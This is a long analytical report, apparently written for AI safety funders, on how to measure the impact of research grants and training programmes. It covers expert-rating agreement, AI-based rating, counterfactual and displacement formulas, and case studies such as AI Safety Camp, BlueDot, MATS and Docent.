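It is much less clear that Docent made a difference. It is designed partly to find corrupted tasks, which is slight evidence that it helped, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Docent or Clio found them. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic says its biggest single source of information about Claude Opus 4's alignment was its automated audits, in which an AI agent questions the model. Other organisations were also reviewing agent records. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by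 analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records from the institute's own tests.

Transluce claims more than the system card supports. In its fundraising appeal, *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, Transluce writes that developers have used its systems "to align frontier models like Claude 4". But Anthropic documented a review of the model's behaviour, and finding a problem is only part of fixing it. Transluce also claims that more than 25 organisations have used Docent, including Google DeepMind and the independent evaluators METR and Apollo. If that is right, it probably matters more than one mention in a system card, but the evaluator should check with some of those organisations.

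Two well-known researchers left supportive comments on the appeal. Neel Nanda wrote that Docent "has been influential", which is relevant evidence, but he gave no example. Ethan Perez of Anthropic praised Transluce's automated testing and its work on understanding models. Anthropic had used Docent, but Perez didn't mention it, so his comment isn't evidence about the tool.

The evaluator would learn more from a short email to Anthropic's reviewers than from further searching. The evaluator could ask which problems they found using Docent, what they changed as a result, and what they would have used instead.

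### Impact case studies in the UK

Since 2014, UK universities have had to describe how their research changed something outside academia. The government's funding bodies assess that research through the Research Excellence Framework (REF), for which each department submits impact case studies. Impact will count for 25% of the next assessment, according to Imperial College London's *Engagement and impact*.

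REF 2029 (2025), which sets the rules for that assessment, requires the research to have made a "distinct and material contribution", meaning that the effect would not have happened without it or would have been much smaller. The department has up to 2,200 words to explain this and must provide evidence from outside the university. According to the University of Warwick, the department can provide up to ten items of evidence, which can include public documents, confidential reports and the names of people who used the research and are willing to confirm it. If the assessors decide that the research made no distinct and material contribution, the case study gets no grade.

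An AI safety funder could copy most of these rules. Preventing harm and changing an organisation's practice both count as impacts. The rules also allow for long delays, since an effect between August 2020 and July 2028 can come from research published as early as 2008. Docent would probably need a statement from Anthropic to qualify, because the system card does not show that the review would have been worse without Docent.

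Some of the rules suit the REF's purpose and would be wrong for a funder's:

- A department with 100 researchers submits six case studies, and the rules tell it to pick the strongest. Six good examples say nothing about how often its research has any effect, which is also the problem with Manifund's list of its best grants.
- Two universities can each claim the same effect if both made a distinct contribution. A funder that added up such claims would count some effects twice.
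- Influence on other academics does not count. A grant that led university researchers to adopt a better test for deception would score nothing.

Good writing also seems to help a case study score well. In a sample of case studies from 2014, 84% of the top-scoring ones described benefits to specific groups and gave evidence of them, compared with 32% of the low-scoring ones. Those qualities deserve higher scores, but the top-scoring case studies also tended to simplify how the research had led to the benefit, so a department that is honest about its doubts may be at a disadvantage. A funder could reduce this problem by having its own evaluator, rather than the grantee, write the case study.

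### Asking experts to rate the work

If nobody has used the work yet, or its users won't discuss it, a funder can ask experts to read it without telling them who wrote it or who paid for it. The experts should also read work by rejected applicants. Because the field is so small, some experts will recognise the author anyway, particularly if the work has already appeared on a forum. The evaluator can ask them to say when they do, and check whether they scored those pieces differently.

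At least two experts should rate each piece independently, because the amount of agreement shows how far to trust the scores. Some agreement happens by chance, and the usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is the share of cases in which the raters agree and e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

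*TASTE*, a 2026 benchmark from Anthropic, provides the best recent evidence on how much AI safety experts agree. Baig, Joren and Benton had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and asked ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then each discussed it with one other researcher and revised their scores.

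Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance (a kappa of about 0.06). Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards across all the scores. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements made with strong confidence after a discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the total.

Recordings of the discussions help explain this. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. Those problems are easy to fix, but the two most common causes are harder. In 23%, the researchers disagreed about factual questions, such as whether a technique would work on other models, and in 21% they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently.

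Experts can be useful even when their agreement is low. Suppose one of two proposals is better and researchers make independent mistakes. If each researcher is right 62% of the time, two will agree 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²). A majority vote of three would be right 68% of the time, and of five, 72%. If each were right 80% of the time, two would agree 68% of the time, which matches the agreement seen for confident judgements. These figures are optimistic, because researchers who trained in the same places probably share some mistakes.

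A funder using a panel should ask raters how confident they are in their scores, let them discuss the work only after each has scored it independently, and ignore small differences in scores. Finished research may be easier to judge than proposals, since raters can see whether it worked.

### Forum votes and the LessWrong review

Votes on a new forum post mostly show what readers thought of it that week. Every winter since 2019, LessWrong users have also nominated, reviewed and voted on posts from the previous calendar year, most of which are between one and two years old by then. Each voter has a limited voting budget, and strong votes use up disproportionately more of it.

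The delay gives readers time to find out whether they used an idea or forgot it, and whether anybody found a mistake. The written reviews are often more useful to an evaluator than the ranking, because a reviewer may explain what they did differently after reading the post. The evaluator can follow up on this user testimony.

The voters are still forum users, so a post that only a company's testing team found useful could easily do badly. They can also see the author's name and the original score. Posts need enough nominations to stay in the running, so most small grants will end up with no rating rather than a low one. Funders could keep the delay without relying on these voters by sending a panel each grantee's best post after 18 months and asking whether it had affected the panel members' own work.

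### Can AI models do the rating?

Expert time is expensive, and some funders, such as Manifund, already use AI for this kind of work. Baig and colleagues built TASTE to measure how well models judge safety research. They selected 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence about both. Models then predicted which proposal in each pair the researcher preferred. They estimate that other experienced researchers would get 77% right.

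Claude Fable 5 got 60%, and every other frontier model tested scored within the range expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, that range is about 40% to 60%, so Fable 5 was barely above it.

Some of the models' errors have simple causes. Changing the order of the two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

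On these results, a funder that let a model choose between similar projects would do little better than tossing a coin. Fable 5 scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the maximum, and later models may do better. A funder can test the model it plans to use on pairs of proposals that its own experts have already judged, showing each pair in both orders. Even a model that matched the experts would only reproduce their taste, since nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were worth funding.

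AI models are better suited to finding where research has been used than to rating its quality. If a model flags a company's system card as mentioning a grantee's tool, a person can check the card in a minute.

### Use without checking

People can also adopt research that is wrong. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None of them cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers in the field that cite any of these runs from 0 to 27.8%. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, and a larger study with two coders is under way.

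The pilot probably understates how much checking goes on, because other researchers usually replicate a result after its publication, when the original paper can no longer cite them. But it does show that readers had no outside check to rely on when these papers came out. If five later projects build on an unchecked method, an evaluator might count five signs of quality even though no one has tested whether the method works.

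A funder could pay another team to replicate the most influential results in its portfolio. This would make most sense for a result that a company already relies on, since a mistake there could do the most damage.

Reviewers seem to agree more about whether a paper documents good practice than about whether it is good. Navaie reports a kappa of 0.79 in a separate audit of eight alignment papers with a fixed scoring guide. An evaluator can use a guide like this alongside a panel, but a carefully documented paper may still be unimportant.

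### Did the influence help?

An evaluator can establish that a company used a grantee's work without knowing whether this was good. The best-known dispute of this kind is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the best-known early version in 2017, and the technique is now very widely used. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives RLHF as an example of a technique that researchers first developed for safety and that also makes AI systems more useful.

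Critics think reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) sped up the race to build more powerful AI. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of its 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Later that year, OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, and competitors hurried to respond. Critics also worry that training a model for human approval hides problems instead of removing them, because people can't reliably judge answers they don't fully understand.

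Defenders point out that RLHF made chatbots much less likely to give offensive or harmful answers, and that newer methods in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems built on it. Christiano argued in 2023 that the idea was obvious enough that others would have developed it fairly soon. He thought that holding it back would have caused people to underestimate what models could do and led to a more abrupt jump later.

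Much of the disagreement depends on timing. If someone else would have developed RLHF a year later, the original research deserves credit for one year of safer chatbots and blame for one year of faster competition. It is hard to say whether the benefit or the harm was larger, because that depends on what safety researchers would have done with an extra year and whether they learned more from having capable models to study.

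The same problem affects any funder that counts uptake by companies. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback, one was about building deliberately misaligned models to study, and none was about keeping an untrustworthy AI under control. Companies keep some research private, so the true proportions may differ. But companies have commercial reasons to work on human feedback. A funder that rewards uptake will be drawn towards research that companies find profitable and might have paid for themselves.

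Evaluators should record how research was used separately from their view of that use's value. Doubt about whether an influence did good or harm greatly reduces its expected value. If an evaluator sees a 60% chance that an influence did good and a 40% chance that it did equal harm, its expected value is 20% (0.6 − 0.4) of what it would be if the good were certain.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The funder expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not from what the money would buy. It also disclosed that Karnofsky had close personal ties to OpenAI researchers, which is a reason to want outside evidence about how the grant turned out.

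Supporters can argue that OpenAI would have gone ahead without the grant, since wealthy backers had already pledged $1 billion, and that a safety-minded director was worth more than anything else $30 million could buy at the time. Critics reply that the grant signaled the field's approval of a company that later intensified competition. If OpenAI would have gone ahead anyway, the money looks less harmful, but the case for the grant then depends almost entirely on the board seat.

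The evidence about the board is mixed. Karnofsky was still a director in 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. He left in 2021. In November 2023 the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, was one of the directors who voted for this. The removal suggests the board had some independence, but Altman was back within days and Toner lost her seat.

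Contribution tracing could narrow this disagreement by looking at particular decisions. For instance, if Karnofsky influenced the terms of the for-profit arm, minutes or earlier drafts should show it, or other directors should remember it. If he didn't, any earlier drafts should look much like the final terms. Even a complete set of minutes wouldn't show whether the world would be safer if OpenAI had grown more slowly.

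## Measuring career changes and training programmes

For career grants and training programmes, an evaluator has to follow people's careers instead of documents. A LinkedIn profile or personal website usually shows whether someone now works in the field. It is much harder to find out whether the programme is the reason, because applicants to AI safety programmes are already interested in AI safety.

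### Looking forward and looking back

An evaluator can check what everyone who joined a programme is doing two years later. This gives a success rate, such as 8 new researchers per 100 participants. Alternatively, the evaluator can ask people who already work in the field what brought them there. This gives the share of them whom a programme influenced, which can be a very different number.

Coefficient Giving looked back in this way in 2020 and 2023. Asya Bergal, who works on its team that funds training programmes, student groups and events, has published some of the 2023 results. The team surveyed people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies. It asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Of the 329 respondents, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was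 funding. The table shows some of the answers.

| Influence | Respondents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective Altruism Global conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals online course | 5 | 2% |

A funder can't work out how often university groups succeed from the 82 people who named one, because the survey doesn't show how many students joined such groups. The 82 would be about 4% of members if their groups had 2,000 members in total, but 0.4% if they had 20,000. Students who joined a group and then lost interest were unlikely to get the survey. Bergal concludes that some easy interventions "reliably influence" people's careers. The survey is good evidence that programmes have influenced many careers, but a funder would need to know how many people took part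 to judge how reliably they do so.

Several programmes can also claim the same success, as universities can in the REF. One former participant told MATS that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". But Apollo's founder had received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund before he joined MATS, and AI Safety Camp's organisers list two Apollo founders among their alumni. Apollo may have needed all three, but it should be counted as one success across them.

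Looking back at what influenced people is better than following participants for finding influences that nobody was tracking. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, was mentioned six times as often as MATS. That comparison is unfair to MATS because the programme only started in the winter of 2021–22, and few of its alumni could have been established in the field by 2023.

### AI Safety Camp

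AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into teams that work with a mentor on a short research project. Its organisers commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research, for which Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. They found 21 who had published on AI since the camp but not before it, excluding the camp project and any follow-on work. Removing everyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field left 8 people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

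Holton and Yagudin also surveyed people from every camp and got 24 replies, about 10% of all participants. Four people said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Four out of 24 is 16.7%, but people with strong opinions are more likely to answer a survey, so they gave more weight to the 7.9%. They finally estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5–10% of participants become researchers because of the camp.

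Publication is a rough test of a career change. Like a citation count, it misses anyone who took a company job and never published, and it includes anyone who wrote one paper and left the field. Deciding which of the 21 had really changed direction also took judgement, and the people involved were not entirely impartial. Arb's two directors had attended the camp and have friends in its community, and one of them, Gavin Leech, is one of the assessment's two examples of a typical researcher produced by the camp. Both directors and the organisers could comment on a draft. However, Holton investigated independently and was surprised by the result, since he had expected nearly everyone to be heading for AI safety anyway.

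### What a new researcher costs

The camp had proposed spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, and Holton and Yagudin assumed about 100 participants. The calculation is simple:

cost per researcher = yearly budget / (participants × share who become researchers because of the camp)

Their headline result is $12,000–30,000 per researcher. The lower figure combines the small budget with the 5% rate, and the higher one combines the large budget with the 10% rate. The other two combinations give $6,000 and a pessimistic $60,000. A donor will usually know the budget, so it makes more sense to fix it and vary only the rate. If the camp spends $300,000, the estimated rates of 5–10% imply $30,000–60,000 per researcher, so the top of the headline range is the best case.

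The table recalculates the cost under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Share converted | Cost each on $60,000 | Cost each on $300,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 21 new authors count | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,000 |
| The 8 plausible cases count | 7.9% | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| Half of the 8 would have become researchers anyway | 4.0% | $15,000 | $76,000 |
| Survey: nobody who didn't reply was converted | 1.6% | $37,000 | $187,000 |

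The highest figure is about 65 times the lowest. Different budget figures account for a factor of five, and different readings of the same participants' careers account for the rest. Even if Holton and Yagudin judged every case correctly, chance would still leave the true rate uncertain. With 8 cases out of 101, its 95% interval runs from about 4% to 15%, or $20,000–74,000 per researcher on the larger budget.

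The last row comes from their most cautious treatment of the survey. They had 24 replies from 249 participants, and assumed that none of the other 225 became researchers because of the camp. That is probably too harsh, and a funder can try less extreme assumptions:

share converted = (4 + 225 × k × 4/24) / 249

Here k is the conversion rate among people who didn't reply, divided by the rate among those who did. If k is 0, the share is 1.6%. If k is 0.5, it is 9.1%, or $33,000 per researcher on the larger budget, and if k is 1, it is 16.7%, or $18,000. The 7.9% from tracking would fit a k of about 0.4, which seems believable. The true share could be even lower than 1.6%, because that figure relies on four people's own reports that the camp was pivotal.

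These figures exclude the participants' own time. If each person spent 100 hours on the camp and could otherwise have earned $30 an hour, that would add $300,000 a year and double the cost per researcher on the larger budget.

Holton and Yagudin compare the camp with the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to people learning AI safety skills, which cost an average of $53,000 a year. They generously assume that each grant produces a new researcher, and still find that the camp costs about the same or less per new researcher. But a six-month grant would cost half the annual figure, which could eliminate the camp's advantage under the larger budget. They also point out that the camp and the grants help people at different stages. Someone might attend the camp and then need a grant, so a funder would have to pay for both.

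### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers the 342 people whom BlueDot, a training organisation, accepted onto an introductory course. BlueDot used their applications to work out how many already worked on AI safety, then searched for all of them online and sent out a survey in January 2024. The number working on AI safety roughly full-time had risen from 18 to 123, or 36% of those accepted.

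Of the 105 extra people, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them get there sooner and do better work. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. BlueDot compared their plans in 2022 with what they did later and with their survey replies, and concluded that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course. In its summary, however, BlueDot drops the word "most" and credits the course with all 20.

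At £440 per student, the course cost about £150,000. That comes to £1,400 for each of the 105 people, £7,500 for each of the 20, or £13,700 each if "most" means 11. The cost per person depends far more on whether the 105 or the 20 are counted than on any small error in the count.

The 20 people are 5.8% of those accepted, close to the bottom of Arb's range for AI Safety Camp. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but both figures depend on an evaluator's guess about what particular people would otherwise have done. BlueDot was also evaluating its own course. ChatGPT came out between the applications and the follow-up, and some people with no interest in AI safety in January 2022 would surely have developed one by 2024 without any course. BlueDot says it didn't know at the time who was attending sessions or doing the reading, so some of the people it counted as successes may have dropped out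 after a week or two.

### MATS and the people who don't reply

MATS, a research fellowship, selects more experienced people than either of these programmes. In 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four rounds and got replies from 72 of them, or 46%. Of those who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or in AI control (keeping an untrustworthy AI from doing harm), and 29% were doing alignment research independently.

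If the 72 respondents were 46% of alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and 85 didn't reply. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 85 were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. Public profiles suggest it was towards the upper end. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined more than 600 current and former participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that around 80% were still in AI safety. It describes this result as preliminary and used no formal definition of an AI safety job. MATS also put the share of its alumni working directly in AI safety or security at about 80% in its call for 2026 applicants.

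The definition of success can change the success rate as much as missing replies do. About five months after a later round, MATS followed up with people who had stayed on for an extension of the programme. It found that 61% were working on AI safety full-time and 22% were doing some safety-related work, so the success rate is 61% or 83% depending on whether the second group counts.

MATS has much less evidence about how many of these people it brought into the field. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but this figure doesn't show how many chose each answer. If "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" means 70%, the expected share of publications that depended on MATS could be anywhere from 16% to 55%. The survey also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend,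 which had been $4,800 a month in summer 2023. People that keen may well have found another way into the field, but their answer is better evidence about the stipend than about the mentoring, which they might not have found elsewhere.

A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that its more engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. It doesn't give a response rate, but 123 replies would be 28% if it had invited all 446 fellows it later counted. When respondents explained how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills can improve the field's research, but a stronger CV may only help one candidate get a job that another would have done just as well.

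MATS published its survey response rate in 2024, which only two of the 17 programmes in a 2026 audit had done. ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps, has since released an assessment that gives its response rate, estimates results for people who didn't reply, and includes staff and overheads in its cost per outcome. ML4Good chose its measures of success after running the bootcamps but before sending out the survey, and it has no comparison group yet.

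### Quality-adjusted research years

A cost per researcher counts someone who leaves after a year the same as someone who stays for twenty. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, commissioned models that measure research time instead. Its *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines a **quality-adjusted research year** as 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, the ability of models to withstand inputs designed to fool them.

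Other kinds of work count for more or less than this:

research years per participant = s × a × ∫ L(t) R(t) P(t) D(t) K(t) dt

The integral runs over the next 60 years. The factor s is the number of scientists the person's job counts as: 10 for a professor and 0.1 for an engineer or PhD student. a is ability relative to the average researcher. L is time spent on research, R is the relevance of the topic, P is productivity relative to the person's peak, D is the discount for work done later, and K is the chance that the person is still in AI. The benefit of a programme is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

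In a simple example from the Center for AI Safety, a $200,000 programme trains 10 undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. They graduate in two years and work until year 60. The programme would lead them to study adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. If every year counts equally, each student contributes an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years. The programme therefore produces an expected 11.6 research years, or 58 per $1 million.

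That figure depends heavily on how soon advanced AI arrives. In the models, research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed, mainly because early work can shape a field while it is still small. In its introduction to the models, the Center for AI Safety also considers 30% plausible, and notes that the rate would be higher if advanced AI arrived sooner. At 20%, one year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now, when today's third-year undergraduates might be finishing their PhDs.

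The next table applies different assumptions to the same 10 undergraduates. The last three rows add a cutoff after which human safety research has no value, perhaps because AI does it all or the outcome is already settled.

| Assumption | Research years per $1 million |
| --- | --- |
| Every year counts equally | 58 |
| Research loses 20% of its value a year | 2.9 |
| Research loses 30% a year | 1.4 |
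| 20% a year, cutoff in 10 years | 2.4 |
| 20% a year, cutoff in 5 years | 1.4 |
| 20% a year, cutoff in 3 years | 0.6 |

A student who needs eight years to finish a PhD would contribute nothing before a five-year cutoff, except for any research done during the degree. An engineer who could start in six months would contribute four and a half years of work. A funder who expects advanced AI soon should therefore prefer programmes for people who are nearly ready to work, even if it thinks students are more talented. Some researchers would instead give more weight to later work, because they expect the most useful safety research to need more advanced models than exist today. If research became 20% more valuable each year, a year of research today would be worth only 0.23 years of research done eight years from now.

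AI Safety Camp's estimated cost-effectiveness also depends on timing. If each new researcher costs $38,000, starts in a year and is as productive as an average scientist, the camp pays about $11,000 per adjusted year with the 20% discount and no cutoff. This rises to $18,000 with a cutoff in five years and $29,000 with a cutoff in three.

The full models account for discounting, lower productivity early in a career and the chance of leaving AI, which together cut the estimated value of student programmes by a factor of 20 to 70. Stipends for undergraduate researchers ranked highest, at 340 research years per $1 million, followed by a student group at a top university, at 140. The Center for AI Safety's own summer course scored 19, and the Atlas Fellowship, an expensive programme for high school students, scored 4.7. The discount rate usually made little difference to this ranking, except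 that the student group did best at very high rates because some of its members were already PhD students.

Most of the inputs were guesses, many made after "a short moment of thought", and the Center for AI Safety calls the analysis a starting point for discussion. Some results should make a funder suspicious of the inputs, such as the estimate that a social event at an AI conference produced 150 research years for $5,200. The measure also gives no value to work by politicians or lobbyists, so a programme that trains people for government would score close to zero however well it did.

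A funder could go further and estimate what a career is worth in lives or money. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* estimates that each year of work by an additional early-career researcher is worth the equivalent of a few million dollars in donations. However, its author now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what a set of sceptical assumptions implies. Research years at least depend on things a programme can check later, such as whether its participants are still in the field and what they work on.

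### Does a job at an AI company count?

Evaluators using any of these measures have to decide how to count people who go to work for companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In the 2024 report from MATS, one of 72 respondents (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, meaning making models more powerful. An earlier version gave the figure as 7%. MATS corrected it after finding that it had counted some people who fell outside the period covered or replied too late for the main data.

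Neither figure shows how many alumni worked at AI companies, because people on the companies' safety teams generally chose "alignment/control". The 2025 data don't help much, since MATS lists 94% of the 18 respondents from one recent round as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab. Those categories must overlap, unless the coding is wrong. In a comment on *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, its author estimated that about 30 people in its dataset, or 4.5%, were at leading AI companies but not on teams explicitly devoted to safety.

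People who count these jobs as successes argue that the companies build the most dangerous models, so someone has to make those models safe from the inside. Staff can test models before release and influence the rules a company sets for itself. One MATS participant who was about to join Anthropic hoped to inform its future safety work and its policies on developing more powerful models. The company also pays the salary, and Holton and Yagudin put base pay for technical staff at $200,000–300,000. They note that the safety funder effectively gets a new researcher's later work for free when industry pays for it. Some people would even count capabilities jobs as mildly useful, arguing that an employee who understands the risks is more likely to respond to new evidence of danger.

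Critics reply that the company also decides what the person works on. It may choose safety research that makes its products easier to sell, such as training on human feedback. A strong safety team can also make the company more attractive to recruits and regulators without slowing it down. Hiring safety researchers leaves fewer people to criticise the company from outside, and those it hires may later move to capabilities work. On this view, when a programme sends most of its graduates to AI companies, charities are paying for those companies' recruitment.

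The answer probably depends on the role. Testing models for dangerous behaviour is much easier to defend than helping to train the next, more powerful one, although the two jobs might be at the same company. A programme should therefore publish its results by both employer and role, and let donors apply their own values. In a hypothetical programme with 100 graduates, 40 work on safety at charities, universities or government bodies, 25 are on companies' safety teams, 10 have other jobs at AI companies and 25 have left the field. Different donors could score it as follows:

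| View | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any job at an AI company helps | 40 + 25 + 10 | 75 |
| Only safety roles help | 40 + 25 | 65 |
| Safety roles help, other company jobs do equal harm | 40 + 25 − 10 | 55 |
| Only work outside the companies helps | 40 | 40 |
| Any job at an AI company does harm | 40 − 25 − 10 | 5 |

The first four views support the programme to some degree, so a donor who holds one of them may not need to settle the argument. The fifth makes the programme nearly worthless. If the 10 people in other company jobs each did ten times as much harm as a safety researcher does good, even a donor who approves of the companies' safety teams would score the programme at −35. Because these 10 people, the smallest group, could decide the result, the programme should ask them what work they do. It should also check a year or two later whether people on the safety teams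 have changed roles.

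## Reasoning about what would have happened without the grant

Whatever a donor thinks of jobs at AI companies, the counterfactual impact of a career grant is easier to estimate if the evaluator splits it into three questions:

- Would another funder have paid?
- If nobody had paid, would the grantee have done the work anyway?
- If the grantee had not taken the job, how well would someone else have done it?

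### A $50,000 career grant

Suppose a fund gives an engineer $50,000 to retrain, and she then spends five years in an AI safety job. The amount is realistic, since BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants for career moves into AI safety or biosecurity, or about $63,000 each. The fund seems to have bought five years of safety work at $10,000 a year. The share it can really claim is:

share = (1 − d) × (1 − a) × (1 − r)

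Here d is the chance that another funder would have paid (**funder displacement**), and a is the chance that she would have made the move with no grant from anyone. **Replaceability**, r, is the share of the good she does in the job that the next candidate would have done. The values in the table are invented.

| Adjustment | Assumption | Years the fund can claim | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
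| None | She works for five years | 5 | $10,000 |
| Funder displacement | 40% chance that another funder would have paid | 3 | $17,000 |
| Doing it anyway | 50% chance that she would have moved without a grant | 1.5 | $33,000 |
| Replaceability | The next candidate would have done 70% as much good | 0.45 | $111,000 |

None of these assumptions is extreme, but together they remove 91% of the apparent effect. The result is very sensitive to the guesses. The fund can claim 1.4 years at $36,000 per year if the guesses are 20%, 30% and 50%, but only 0.06 years at $833,000 per year if they are 60%, 70% and 90%. Replaceability accounts for most of that gap, because raising r from 50% to 90% cuts the years the fund can claim to a fifth, while raising d from 20% to 60% only halves them.

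An evaluator should apply the formula to each grantee separately before averaging. Strong applicants can often find other money and would often have moved anyway, but they are hard to replace. Weak applicants tend to be the opposite. Suppose half of a fund's grantees are strong (d = 70%, a = 70%, r = 20%) and half are weak (d = 10%, a = 30%, r = 90%). The formula gives shares of 7.2% and 6.3%, which average about 6.8%. Averaging the three inputs first would give 13.5%, twice the correct figure.

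### Would another funder have paid?

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that, without the grant, other funders would have reacted to the gap in funding rather than behaving as they did.

GiveWell puts numbers on this for its global health grants. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) looks at a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine. In Sokoto State, Nigeria, GiveWell saw a 20% chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would step in if it did not pay. In Togo it saw a 65% chance. It does not treat the displaced money as wasted, because the other funder would spend it on something else, which GiveWell thought would be about 14% as valuable. Displacement therefore multiplies the value of a grant by:

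1 − d × (1 − w)

Here w is the value of the other funder's alternative, relative to the grant. The multiplier is 83% in Sokoto and 44% in Togo. GiveWell estimated that, overall, the programme did about 30 times as much good per dollar as cash transfers in Sokoto and 11 times as much in Togo. The difference in displacement alone would reduce Sokoto's 30 to about 16, so other differences must explain the rest of the gap. When a reader asked whether GiveWell's percentages were arbitrary, a staff member agreed that they were "necessarily subjective guesses".

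w is probably much higher than 14% for AI safety, since a funder that would have paid for the engineer is likely to have similar applicants waiting. If that funder's next grant is half as good as hers, the fund can claim 0.6 years instead of 0.45. If the next grant is just as good, the fund can claim 0.75 years, the same as with no displacement.

The answer also depends on when the fund made the grant. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, written by one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers in late 2024, argued that small applicants had few other places to go because most major funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. In August 2026, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* cited other funders with large programmes for career transitions. Both posts may be biased, since the first appealed for money and the second justified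 closing the fund, but small applicants do have more options now. The *AI safety funder bulletin* for November 2026 lists six funders that take general applications. An evaluator should therefore assume that a $50,000 grant made this year is more likely to have displaced other funding than one made in 2019.

The six funders' decisions may not be independent, though. If each had a separate 20% chance of funding the engineer, the chance that at least one would do so is 74%. If they share so many donors and advisers that they amount to two independent decisions, the chance is 36%. According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving handed its career grants programme to BlueDot in September 2026, with a grant to support it. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are the donors behind both the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest main round and much of Lightcone Commons' first round.

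Grants can also attract money from other funders, an effect GiveWell calls leverage. In an example from GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018), a charity spends $5,000 on pills, which leads a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives, but the government's money would otherwise have saved 250. The charity can therefore claim credit for saving 750 lives, at $6.67 each. The same reasoning applies to a $200,000 seed grant that brings in $300,000 from a second AI safety funder. If the second funder would otherwise have spent its money on work 80% as good, the first funder can add $60,000 to the value of its own grant, not $300,000.

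### When the work would have happened later

The formula leaves out a common case, in which the engineer would have changed careers without the grant, but later. Suppose that in the 50% of cases where she would have moved anyway, she would have done so a year later, and that she would leave the field on the same date either way. The grant then adds five years of work in half the cases and one year in the other half, an average of three. After the adjustments for displacement and replaceability, the fund can claim 0.54 years instead of 0.45.

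A grant that only brings someone into the field sooner should get credit only for the time gained, which is a small addition. BlueDot, for example, claims only that its 2022 course brought most of its new entrants into the field sooner. If the typical gain was six months, the course should get credit for half a year of work by a person who goes on to work for ten years. Counting all ten years would overstate the effect twentyfold.

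Research works the same way, as in the dispute over RLHF. If a grant leads an AI company to adopt a better safety test in January 2027 instead of January 2028, the fund can claim credit only for the test's benefits during 2027.

A head start is worth more if something important happens during it. Suppose the test matters only if it catches one especially dangerous model, and the company has a 15% chance of finishing that model in 2027. The head start is then worth 15% of the test's total value. People who expect advanced AI very soon can reasonably put that figure much higher, because for them a result that arrives a year late may be useless.

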